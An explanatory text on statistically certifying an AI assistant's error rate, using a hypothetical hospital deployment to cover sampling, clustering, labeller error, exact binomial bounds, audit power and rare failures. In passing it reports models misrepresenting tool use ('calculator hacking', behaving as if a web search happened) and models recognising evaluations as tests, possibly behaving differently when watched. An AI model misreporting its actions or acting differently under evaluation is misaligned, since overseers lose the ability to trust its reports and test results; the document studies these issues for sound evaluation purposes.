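| Population and period | Every answer shown in the last three months | Every case the claim covers could enter the sample | Some wards, topics or weeks are missing from the log |
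| Error | Following the answer would breach the manual in force that day | All labellers judge the same thing | Experts agree on the facts but not on the label |
| Labeller | Two experts in the procedures, and a third for disagreements | The labels match the truth | A second expert marks different answers wrong |
| Verdict rule | Certify if the upper confidence bound on θ is at most 10% | The 5% limit on false acceptance applies | The auditor changes the system or the rule after seeing labels |

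### Answers, conversations and tasks

Suppose 4% of the assistant's answers are wrong and every conversation contains ten answers. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34% of conversations contain at least one. The figure could be as low as 4% if the errors all fall in the same few conversations, and it is 40% if no two errors share a conversation. The error rate per answer is the same in all three cases, so a hospital that wants to know how often a nurse completes a night transfer correctly has to sample transfers and judge each one as a whole.

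Published results sometimes don't report failure rates in the unit that matters to users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a model disclosure from which readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, although users receive responses, not prompts.

The unit also affects how much the auditor learns from each label. Suppose the experts label 300 answers by reading 30 conversations of ten answers each. This saves time because they read the background to each conversation only once. But if a nurse asks ten questions about a procedure that the hospital has just rewritten, the answers may all be wrong for the same reason, and the tenth label adds little to the first nine.

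The intraclass correlation ρ is here the correlation between the correctness of two answers in the same conversation. With m answers per conversation, clustering multiplies the sampling variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 300 labels give the same precision as 300/2.8, or about 107, independent ones. At an observed error rate of 8%, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

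Labelling more answers from the same 30 conversations can't fix this, because the effective number of labels stays below 30/0.2 = 150 however long the conversations are. Spreading the original 300 labels over 100 conversations, three in each, raises the effective number to 214.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *GEMCo* (2026) found correlations of 0.031 to 0.040 between labelled passages in the same counselling conversation. At 0.04, the hospital's 300 clustered labels would give about as much information as 220 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no loss of precision from clustering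 on Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, because its users rarely repeat a prompt.

Putting the effective number into a formula for independent labels gives only an approximation. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts nested within individuals and found that accurate intervals also need the right degrees of freedom, which account for estimating the variation from only a few individuals.

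For a claim about the log itself, the hospital can avoid the clustering problem by drawing 300 answers at random from all 10,000. If it draws conversations at random and then one answer from each, answers in short conversations are more likely to be selected, so the auditor has to weight each label by the number of answers in its conversation. Clustering still matters for a claim about future answers, because the log comes from a limited number of conversations.

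### Cases missing from the list

The sampling frame is the list from which an auditor draws cases. Suppose the hospital's log omits answers given on ward tablets, which make up a fifth of all answers. Even if the auditor knew that exactly 4% of the logged answers were wrong, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.8 × 4% = 3.2% to 3.2% + 20% = 23.2%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study filters that pass some items to reviewers and discard the rest. They prove that a procedure that sees only labels on the passed items, and must be valid in all cases, can't rule out that every discarded item is relevant, because those labels are compatible with that possibility. The auditor therefore has to label some of the discarded items.

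Their result also applies to document search in an assistant like the hospital's. An expert who sees only the retrieved passages can check the answer against them, but can't tell whether the search missed the relevant page. Experts should therefore judge answers against the whole manual.

If the hospital wants to audit the search separately, it has to sample question-passage pairs that the search rejected. It also has to choose the target rate carefully, because relevant pairs are rare. If 1% of all pairs are relevant, the search could miss half of them and still meet a target that limits missed relevant pairs to 0.5% of all pairs.

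The auditor can't tell from the labels whether the sampling frame is incomplete, but can look for gaps by comparing the log with an independent count by ward and week, such as the number of answers on the vendor's invoice.

### Systems that choose which output to use

Even a complete sampling frame can be the wrong one if people use only some of a system's outputs. Suppose the assistant drafts five answers to each question and shows the one with the highest confidence score, and that 5% of all drafts are wrong. The error rate among shown answers could be anywhere from 0%, if a correct draft always ranks first, to 25%, if every wrong draft belongs to a different question and ranks first. A random sample of drafts would give an error rate of about 5% in both cases.

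In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) measured this effect in surrogates, models used in place of expensive experiments to predict their results. Each surrogate scored a pool of N candidates and selected the one with the highest predicted value, its champion. A surrogate failed if it overestimated the champion's true value by more than a fixed tolerance. A conventional audit checks random candidates and estimates p, the share that the surrogate overestimates by that much. The failure rate among champions can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and this upper limit is practically 1 when p is 0.25 and N is 1,000.

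In one task, the candidates were 576 settings of a classifier for breast-cancer data. Ma and Zhao had trained the classifier with every setting, so they knew the true results. They fitted two surrogates with the same procedure and the same kind of training data, and the conventional audit gave overestimation rates of 0.247 and 0.252. But when they used the surrogates to select from pools of 1,000, one had a failure rate of 0.000 and the other 1.000. The second surrogate's overestimates were among the candidates it ranked highest, which are always selected but seldom appear in a random sample.

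Like the twins, ten surrogates built with the same recipe on another task had similar audited rates, between 0.28 and 0.33, but diverged as the pools grew. The failure rate approached 1 for four of them, fell below 0.01 for five, and settled at 0.13 for the last.

Their alternative audit repeats the deployed procedure. In each round, the auditor draws a new pool of the size used in deployment, lets the surrogate select its champion, and runs the real experiment only on that champion. About 300 rounds without a failure are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. With pools of 100, an audit of random candidates would have to show that p is at most 0.0001 to reach the same conclusion. One cautious surrogate in the study overestimated 4.8% of random candidates, so it would be rejected under that standard even though it never failed on the champions it selected.

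The 300 rounds show only that champions are about as good as predicted. Showing that they are close to the best candidate in the pool takes many more experiments. Ma and Zhao needed at least 5,990 in simulations with pools of 100 and a failure limit of 10%, and they prove that the number must grow with the size of the pool under any audit design. The deployer therefore needs to decide which failure matters before choosing the audit.

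Ma and Zhao's tasks involved tuning and designing machine-learning models, not answering questions, so their failure rates don't apply to the hospital. Their reasoning about selection does apply, so if the assistant chooses among drafts, the experts should label the answer it shows. Ma and Zhao also treat each audit result as valid for only one trained surrogate, and require a new audit after retraining or a change in the task.

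### Auditing before launch

A log of shown answers exists only once the assistant is in use. Hospitals can collect evidence earlier through silent deployment, or shadow mode, in which a system runs on live cases but staff don't see its outputs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial of this kind at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual outcomes month by month. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, another team began by running an X-ray system this way in Britain's National Health Service.

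In a silent trial, staff don't see the system's outputs, so the outputs can't change the outcomes that evaluators later use to score the system. But the trial also can't show how staff will use the outputs. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* therefore treats silent deployment as a check on local validity, and recommends evaluating the whole workflow once people act on the outputs. Methods for silent trials also vary, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance.

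The hypothetical hospital could run its assistant silently on the questions that staff now email to the infection-control team. But those questions only approximate the target domain, because staff may ask a quick assistant things they would never put in an email.

A developer replacing one model with another has a closer substitute, the conversations that users had with the old model. OpenAI published a method for using them in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proceed in five steps:

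1. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model, keeping everything up to and including the chosen message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix the list of misbehaviours and the grading instructions, and an automatic judge measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
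5. After release, the same judge grades real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use, and used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues first compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused bad behaviour. Among the categories both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the existing tests correctly predicted seven (54%).

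The simulation had less of an advantage over a simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it had the smaller error in eight. It therefore seems most useful when behaviour changes substantially, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

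The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Since the users' requests were unchanged, any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

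Tools are especially hard to simulate because their results depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second model imitated the tools' responses. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. The imitator and the judge both used GPT-5.4, so a different judge might still detect differences.

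The sampling frame limits what the forecasts cover. For the main study, OpenAI excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the sample would include no traffic from a hospital using the model under a business contract. Outside auditors can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A simulation of one million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

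The sampling period also matters. In the typical category, a single model's misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week than the rate did between successive models, though OpenAI's changes to its instructions during those weeks may explain part of the variation. A hospital that samples one quiet week could also get an unrepresentative error rate.

### How realistic simulated audits look

A developer without suitable past conversations has to invent some, and models can often identify these as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations, but only 5.12% of the simulated deployment conversations and 5.38% of the real ones. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results aren't reliable evidence of how it will behave in use.

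*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how realistic Petri's audits are. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools while another model responds. The paper cites earlier 2026 studies in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits, and in which models rated 95% of Petri audits as less realistic than the real conversations paired with them.

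Ahlqvist and colleagues' main measure is the realism win rate, which is how often the tested model judges an audit to be more realistic than a real conversation. They adopted it from earlier work by Kissane and colleagues. The rate would be 50% if audits and real conversations were indistinguishable. To raise this rate, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditing model write four versions of each action, revise each one twice using the tested model's criticism, and continue with the version the tested model found most realistic.

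| Tested model | Standard audit | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Subject matter could explain some of the remaining gap, because the real conversations were 20 ordinary WildChat exchanges and many of the audits staged dramatic temptations. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started audits from the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the same task, neither technique alone reached a 20% win rate on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. These rates depend on the models' own judgements of realism, which the researchers didn't validate against human judgements.

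Even a realistic scenario does not show how often it arises. If the hospital invents 300 convincing questions and half concern controlled drugs, the error rate describes a hospital where half the questions do. Invented questions are useful for finding faults before launch, but a certificate for the target domain requires cases drawn from that domain.

### What counts as wrong, and who decides

Whether the assistant passes the audit can depend on what counts as an error. Suppose that 18 of 300 sampled answers give the wrong procedure, and another 18 tell staff to ask a supervisor although the manual covers the question. The error rate is 6% if unnecessary referrals are acceptable and 12% if they aren't. The hospital should decide how to label such cases before the audit, using answers from outside the sample, because people deciding afterwards would know which choice lets the assistant pass.

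Experts also make mistakes, and more labels won't remove a consistent bias. If they overlook a fraction b of the wrong answers and mark a fraction a of the right ones as wrong, the expected share of answers marked wrong is

θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a.

With a true error rate of 12%, b = 25% and a = 1%, this comes to 9.9%. The assistant then appears to be within the tolerance when it isn't, and a larger sample would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. The experts' mistakes can also make a good assistant look worse than it is. With θ = 6%, b = 10% and a = 5%, the experts would mark 10.1% of the answers wrong.

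Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume perfect labels in their main results, and relax this assumption only when the auditor knows the minimum share of relevant items that labellers catch. Similarly, if the experts catch at least 75% of wrong answers, the true error rate is at most the rate at which they mark answers wrong, divided by 0.75. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the hospital must then show that the experts would mark at most 7.5% of answers wrong. It can estimate the share of errors they catch by mixing in answers with known faults, provided those faults are as hard to spot as real ones.

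Having two experts label the same answers independently can expose mistakes, but simple agreement is a poor measure when most answers are right. Suppose both experts mark 15 of 300 answers wrong, both accept 267, and each marks nine wrong that the other accepts. They agree on 94% of the answers. Anglin recommends several measures for such comparisons, including percent positive agreement, which here is twice the number of answers both mark wrong divided by the total number of "wrong" marks from the two experts, or 30/48 (62.5%).

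Both experts find an error rate of 8%, but they disagree about which answers are wrong. The rate would be 11% (33 of 300) if a third expert upheld every objection, and 5% if the third expert upheld only the shared ones. The hospital therefore needs to choose the third expert and the rule for settling disagreements before anyone knows how many disagreements there are.

Agreement between labellers doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two experts may both remember the old isolation period. Labellers also need the right expertise. When physicians graded ChatGPT's answers about drugs, the error rates differed by up to 23 points depending on the physicians' experience. Labellers should have the current manual to hand and shouldn't see the assistant's confidence score, which could influence their judgement.

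### Keeping certification labels separate from tuning

After labelling 300 answers, the hospital might find that most of the errors concern isolation periods, correct the assistant's instructions, and test it again on the same 300 questions. The error rate would probably fall, but the hospital chose the correction to fix those particular errors. The new rate is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant performs on the thousands of questions that nobody checked.

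Trying several versions on the same labels causes a similar problem. Suppose ten versions of the assistant all have error rates just above 10%, and the hospital certifies whichever one passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The hospital can restore the 5% limit by choosing the ten versions in advance and testing each at δ = 0.5%, though a good version then needs stronger evidence to pass.

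Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state that the auditor must finalize the system, or the list of candidate systems, before seeing the labels that will be used to certify it. Even learning only that a system failed counts as seeing them, because the developer may change the system in response. The labels then become design data. The hospital can use them to improve the system, but certifying the revised system requires fresh labels or a procedure for repeated testing that the auditor chose beforehand. A hospital that can afford 300 labels might use 100 for tuning and keep the other 200 unseen for certification.

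Williams and colleagues' records show how difficult this is. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, one day before they looked at the outcomes. Their planned test against OpenAI's existing prompts gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage) of 0.135 for the March forecasts and 0.006 for the April ones. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected mistakes in the comparison figures, and the p-value became 0.047. Although that is below the usual threshold of 0.05, they say readers should not treat the result as confirmatory.

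## How many labels a verdict needs

Suppose the hospital keeps 200 labelled answers for certification, and the experts mark 15 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 7.5%, below the 10% tolerance. But an assistant that is wrong exactly 10% of the time would make 15 or fewer errors in about 14% of such samples, and the hospital allows only a 5% chance of false acceptance. The hospital therefore can't certify the assistant on this result, though it could have with 12 errors.

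The cut-off of 12 comes from the simplest valid audit. The auditor chooses a sample size n, draws that many answers at random, asks the experts to label them and counts the errors, E. The auditor then uses n and E to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate θ, and certifies the assistant if the bound is at most α. The calculation assumes that the labels are correct and independent, and that the auditor looks at the result only once. The labels may not be independent if many answers come from the same conversation.

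### The exact bound

If the true error rate is p, the probability of at most E errors among n answers is the binomial tail

F(E; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from 0 to E and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. This probability falls as p rises, because a worse system is less likely to make so few errors. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound U, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934, is the value of p at which F(E; n, p) = δ. If the true error rate were above U, a count as low as E would have a probability below δ. If every answer is wrong, U is 1.

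Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Available Guardrails* that U ≤ α exactly when F(E; n, α) ≤ δ, because F falls steadily as the error rate rises. The auditor can therefore reach a verdict without calculating U. The assistant passes if a system exactly at the tolerance would do this well at most 5% of the time.

Let e* be the largest number of errors that passes. A system with θ > α passes with probability F(e*; n, θ), which is less than F(e*; n, α) and so less than δ. This limit on false acceptance holds for any sample size, without approximation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) contains the matching proof for lower bounds, and attributes the method's caution to counts being whole numbers. With 100 labels, for example, a system with a 10% error rate makes at most 4 errors 2.4% of the time and at most 5 errors 5.8% of the time. The auditor can therefore allow only 4 errors,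 which keeps the probability of false acceptance below half of the permitted 5%.

Software computes U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters E + 1 and n − E. *RubricWorld* (2026) explains that this formula is only a way to compute the bound, even though beta distributions often represent prior beliefs.

If there are no errors, the tail is (1 − α)ⁿ. For a tolerance of 10%, 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, so 29 labels without an error are enough. A tolerance of 1% requires 299. The number needed is about 3/α, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is almost exactly 3. Each allowed error raises the requirement. At a tolerance of 10%, the auditor needs 46 labels to allow one error, 61 to allow two and 103 to allow five.

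One or two labels can decide a small audit. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests rules for when a language model should answer, with a tolerance of 50% for one of the error rates. One rule made 8 errors in 22 certification cases and failed because the upper bound on its error rate was 56%. Another made 6 errors in 22 and passed with a bound of 47%.

### The chance that a good system passes

A valid audit may still refuse a certificate to most good systems. If the true error rate is θ, the power of the audit is the probability of making no more errors than the limit allows:

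power = F(e*; n, θ).

Priye and colleagues call this quantity "availability" and use it to plan audits before anyone labels a case. Across 432 combinations of settings, the formula's predictions differed from simulated pass rates by an average of 0.067 percentage points.

With 100 labels, an assistant with a 5% error rate, half the tolerance, passes only 44% of the time. To give the same assistant an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs 179 labels, with at most 11 errors allowed. The table gives the probability of passing for three sample sizes.

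| True error rate | 100 labels (at most 4 errors) | 179 labels (at most 11) | 300 labels (at most 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 63% | 94% | over 99% |
| 5% | 44% | 81% | 95% |
| 7% | 16% | 40% | 56% |
| 8% | 9% | 22% | 30% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

An assistant that errs 8% of the time is good enough for the hospital, but even with 300 labels it is refused a certificate in seven audits out of ten. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the system is bad, since the sample may have been too small to tell an 8% error rate from a 10% one.

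Round numbers can be a poor choice of sample size. Using 103 labels instead of 100 allows a fifth error and raises the power at a 5% error rate from 44% to 59%. A 102nd label slightly reduces the power, because it gives the assistant another chance to make an error without raising the number of errors allowed. Auditors should therefore choose a sample size at which that number has just gone up.

The formula requires a guess at θ, which the benchmark can supply. If the hospital expects the published 4% to hold, it can plan for 116 labels, which allow six errors and give 82% power. A wrong guess can't invalidate the certificate, because the 5% limit on false acceptance doesn't depend on the guess. At worst, the hospital has a lower chance of certifying the assistant than it planned for.

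### Easier bounds and their costs

Many evaluations of language models report the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. If the sample has no errors, the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width even though a small sample can't show that the system is perfect.

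Bowyer and colleagues also consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. They prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better in small samples. This is reasonable advice for describing a benchmark result, but their simulations averaged over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas the limit on false acceptance must hold for every unacceptable system, including one just over the tolerance. With 100 labels, the one-sided Wilson bound would allow five errors, so an assistant with an error rate just above 10% would pass about 5.8% of the time. A hospital might accept that for the extra power, but it couldn't claim a 5% limit.

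The Hoeffding bound is valid at every sample size and easy to calculate by hand. With probability at least 1 − δ,

θ ≤ E/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If the observed error rate is 5%, certifying a tolerance of 10% requires the square-root term to be at most 0.05, which takes 600 labels. With the exact bound, 120 labels are enough at the same observed rate (6 errors).

Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it covers the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. It must therefore allow for a variance as high as 0.25, that of a fair coin, while an error that occurs 10% of the time has a variance of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It also replaces the exact tail probability with a simpler upper bound. The gap widens at low tolerances because the number of labels required grows with 1/α² under Hoeffding's inequality and with 1/α under the exact calculation. After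 a sample with no errors, Hoeffding's inequality requires 150 labels to certify a tolerance of 10% and 14,979 to certify 1%, while the exact calculation requires 29 and 299.

The Hoeffding bound is still useful for graded scores, such as half marks for an incomplete answer, because the binomial formula covers only right and wrong. There is little reason to use the bound for counts. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hoeffding margin to get a convenient formula in a proof, but recommends the exact beta quantile for implementation.

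### Margins and groups

A system can pass overall and still do badly on one group of cases. The hospital might want separate certificates for dosing, isolation, transfers and so on, with at most a 5% chance (δ) that any of them is wrong. As with several versions of one system, it can divide δ equally among the groups (the Bonferroni correction). Each of J groups then has to pass at δ/J, which is 0.1% with 50 groups.

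Priye and colleagues calculated how many labels each group needs for 80% power at a tolerance of 10%. The totals below assume that all groups have the same sample size.

| Groups certified together | True error rate | Labels per group | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

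Going from one group to 50 multiplies the labels per group by 2.5. Raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies them by 30. An approximation based on the normal distribution explains the difference:

n ≈ [(a·√(α(1 − α)) + b·√(θ(1 − θ))) / (α − θ)]².

Here a depends on the permitted chance of false acceptance and b on the power. For 80% power, b is 0.84. With one group, a is 1.645, and with 50 groups it is 3.09. a grows slowly because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly, so raising it by less than two standard deviations makes a false acceptance 50 times rarer. When the number of groups, J, is large, the labels needed per group grow roughly with the logarithm of J.

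The formula divides by the square of the margin α − θ. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of n, so detecting a margin one fifth as wide takes about 25 times as many labels. The noise is also somewhat greater at 9% than at 5%, which accounts for most of the remaining difference. The approximation gives 183 labels for one group at 5%, 493 for 50 groups at 5% and 13,640 for 50 groups at 9%, not far from the exact figures.

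Even with one group, a hospital whose assistant errs 9% of the time would need about 5,400 labels for 80% power. It would often do better to improve the assistant and audit the new version. The hospital could also widen the margin by raising the tolerance, but only if it does so before seeing the labels and is willing to accept more errors.

The 80% power in the table also applies to each group separately. Of 50 good groups, an average of 40 would receive certificates. If the results were independent, all 50 would pass in only about one in 70,000 audits. A hospital that can't launch until every group passes needs far more labels than the table gives.

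The hospital also has to obtain enough cases from each group. Priye and colleagues consider a group that makes up half the traffic and on which the system makes no errors. A random sample of 58 cases contains 29 from this group on average, which is the minimum for a certificate, but it contains at least 29 only 55% of the time. For a group with 1% of the traffic, the auditor would have to label about 2,900 random answers to find 29. If the question shows which group a case belongs to, the hospital can instead draw the 29 directly from that group's part of the log.

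The groups need not share δ equally. Priye and colleagues allow any division that adds up to at most δ, provided the auditor chooses it before seeing the certification labels. With five groups and an equal split, each group is tested at 1% and needs at least 44 labels. If the hospital gives 4% to controlled drugs, which are hard to sample, and 0.25% to each of the other four, the minimum becomes 31 for controlled drugs and 57 for the others. In simulations where the true error rates were known, the best division raised the share of traffic served under a certificate by an average of 3.8 percentage points. A division based on estimates from a small planning sample raised it by 1.1 points.

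Trying several cut-offs for one system increases the number of labels needed, in the same way as certifying several groups. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes a method that tests G cut-offs for deciding which clinical predictions to use, so it calculates each bound at δ/G. Its guarantee also requires independence between patients.

### Whether the benchmark can save labels

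The hospital already has benchmark results with a 4% error rate and might want to count them as evidence, so that its experts can label fewer answers. A simple way to do this is to describe the likely values of θ with a Bayesian prior distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). If the experts find E errors in n labelled answers, the distribution becomes Beta(a + E, b + n − E), so a and b act like earlier counts of wrong and right answers.

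Beta(4, 96) treats the benchmark as if it were 100 labels from the hospital, four of them errors. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. Suppose the experts then find 5 errors in 50 answers.

| Prior | Mean before the audit | Mean after the audit | Probability that θ ≤ 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 96), from the benchmark | 4% | 6.0% | 97% |
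| Beta(1, 1), flat | 50% | 11.5% | 40% |

Both rows use the same 50 labels, exactly 10% of which marked errors. An auditor who requires a 95% probability to certify would pass the assistant with the benchmark prior and refuse it with the flat one. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that benchmark questions are as informative about this hospital as its own questions. Of the 150 cases used to calculate the 6.0%, 100 are benchmark cases.

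Such a rule no longer limits false acceptance to 5%. With the benchmark prior, it passes any sample of 50 with at most five errors, so an assistant that is wrong 12% of the time would pass 44% of the time. The exact test allows only one error in 50.

The benchmark prior increases power, but for a broad class of tests, none of that increase can be kept once the 5% limit is restored. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) prove this in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*. The outside data are already known when the new trial begins, so a rule that uses them is just a rule about the new data, such as "pass if there are at most five errors". For a single error rate, statisticians have long known that a simple limit on the number of errors gives the most powerful test at its own false-acceptance rate, so no use of the benchmark can beat it at that rate.

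The same is true in the hospital example. To bring false acceptance below 5%, the auditor could raise the required probability from 95% to 99.9%. The rule with the benchmark prior would then pass only samples with zero or one error, the same samples that pass the exact test.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also tested methods that borrow less when the old and new data disagree. Their example was a trial with 40 children that had to show a response rate above 20%. Without outside data, the trial needed 13 responses. One of these methods lowered the requirement to 11 by borrowing from a trial in which 12 of 40 adults had responded. When the researchers tightened the criterion to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the requirement went back to 13.

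Comparisons of borrowing methods can be misleading if they ignore changes in the rate of false acceptances (false positives). *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) therefore compares each method with a plain test that has the same actual, not just nominal, false-positive rate. *Bayesian methods*, about a planned sepsis trial, openly accepts a higher false-positive rate in exchange for the power its prior adds, and acknowledges that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain.

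Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues don't reject borrowing outside evidence, since it makes correct decisions more likely when it matches the new setting. Someone with good reason to trust the evidence may prefer that benefit to a guarantee covering every possible error rate. The hospital, however, doesn't know whether the benchmark matches its deployment. It can use the benchmark to plan the sample size and still base the certificate only on its own labels.

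### A lower limit for any method

Han and colleagues show that similar labelling requirements apply to a harder task, for any possible method. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. For each of K classes, the classifier needs a threshold for including that class in the set. The thresholds should make the set contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time for every class, without making it needlessly large.

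Their theorem concerns the labels needed to meet this requirement and place every threshold within ε of its best value. If the auditor decides in advance to label the same number of cases from each class, that number must grow in proportion to log K/ε² in the worst case, so halving ε requires about four times as many labels. This holds even if the method has full information about the labelled source domain and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the target domain.

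For the proof, Han and colleagues pair up the classes and construct two possible versions of each pair. The versions look the same without target labels, but the two classes' correct thresholds are swapped. A method that places every threshold accurately must work out which version of each pair is true. After n labels from a pair, the chance of choosing the wrong version is at least about e^(−Cε²n), where C is a constant. With K/2 pairs, the chances of error add up, so each must be about 1/K or smaller, which takes about log K/(Cε²) labels per pair.

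The planning formula contained the same two factors, the inverse square of the required precision and the logarithm of the number of groups. This suggests that a better calculation would still have produced large numbers in the table. An assumption linking the two domains, such as label shift, could reduce the number of labels needed, but the auditor would need evidence for that assumption.

The theorem describes a worst case for small ε and doesn't cover procedures that choose which class to label next based on earlier results. It also doesn't give a usable sample size, because its constants are unspecified. Han and colleagues' own audit procedure needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before it can exclude any class from any set, given 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence in all thresholds together. With fewer labels, every set includes every class, which is valid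 but uninformative.

The sets can still be large when every class has the minimum number of labels. On a dataset of human action recordings, the procedure's sets with 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those of an ordinary method without the joint guarantee, and with 149 labels they were 2.25 times as large. If the labels come from a random stream and class sizes are unequal, rare classes can also fall short of the minimum. In a simulation with 345 classes, some of them ten times as common as others, there were enough labels in total to give every class the 91 it required. But many of the labels went to the common classes, and on average 59% of the classes still had no usable threshold.

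### Rare and severe failures

The hospital may also want to know how often the assistant gives a dose that could seriously harm a patient, and even a rate of 0.1% might be too high. Certifying that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 labelled answers, none of them dangerous. Certifying that it is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956, about three times as many as the hospital's log contains.

A sample of 300 provides little evidence about rates this low. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the sample will contain none 74% of the time, even though the log probably contains about ten. After 300 clean labels, the upper bound on the dangerous-answer rate is 1%, or 100 dangerous answers in the next 10,000.

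The lower bound is no more informative. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes samples of model outputs that contain no harmful case. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for such samples is zero, so the data are compatible with both a system that never fails and one that rarely fails. When failures are rare, a lower bound above zero usually requires a very large sample.

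Finding one dangerous answer in 300 would prove that such answers occur, but it would give only a very rough estimate of how often. The one-sided 95% bounds would be 0.017% and 1.6%, which differ by a factor of more than 90. The hospital could start investigating that answer and search for others like it without a more precise estimate. However, the auditor can't use the results of such a search to estimate how common dangerous answers are without knowing how likely each case was to be selected. For the rarest failures, the hospital has to rely on other protection, such as a rule that staff confirm every dose in the manual before giving it.

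## Using an automatic judge to supplement human labels

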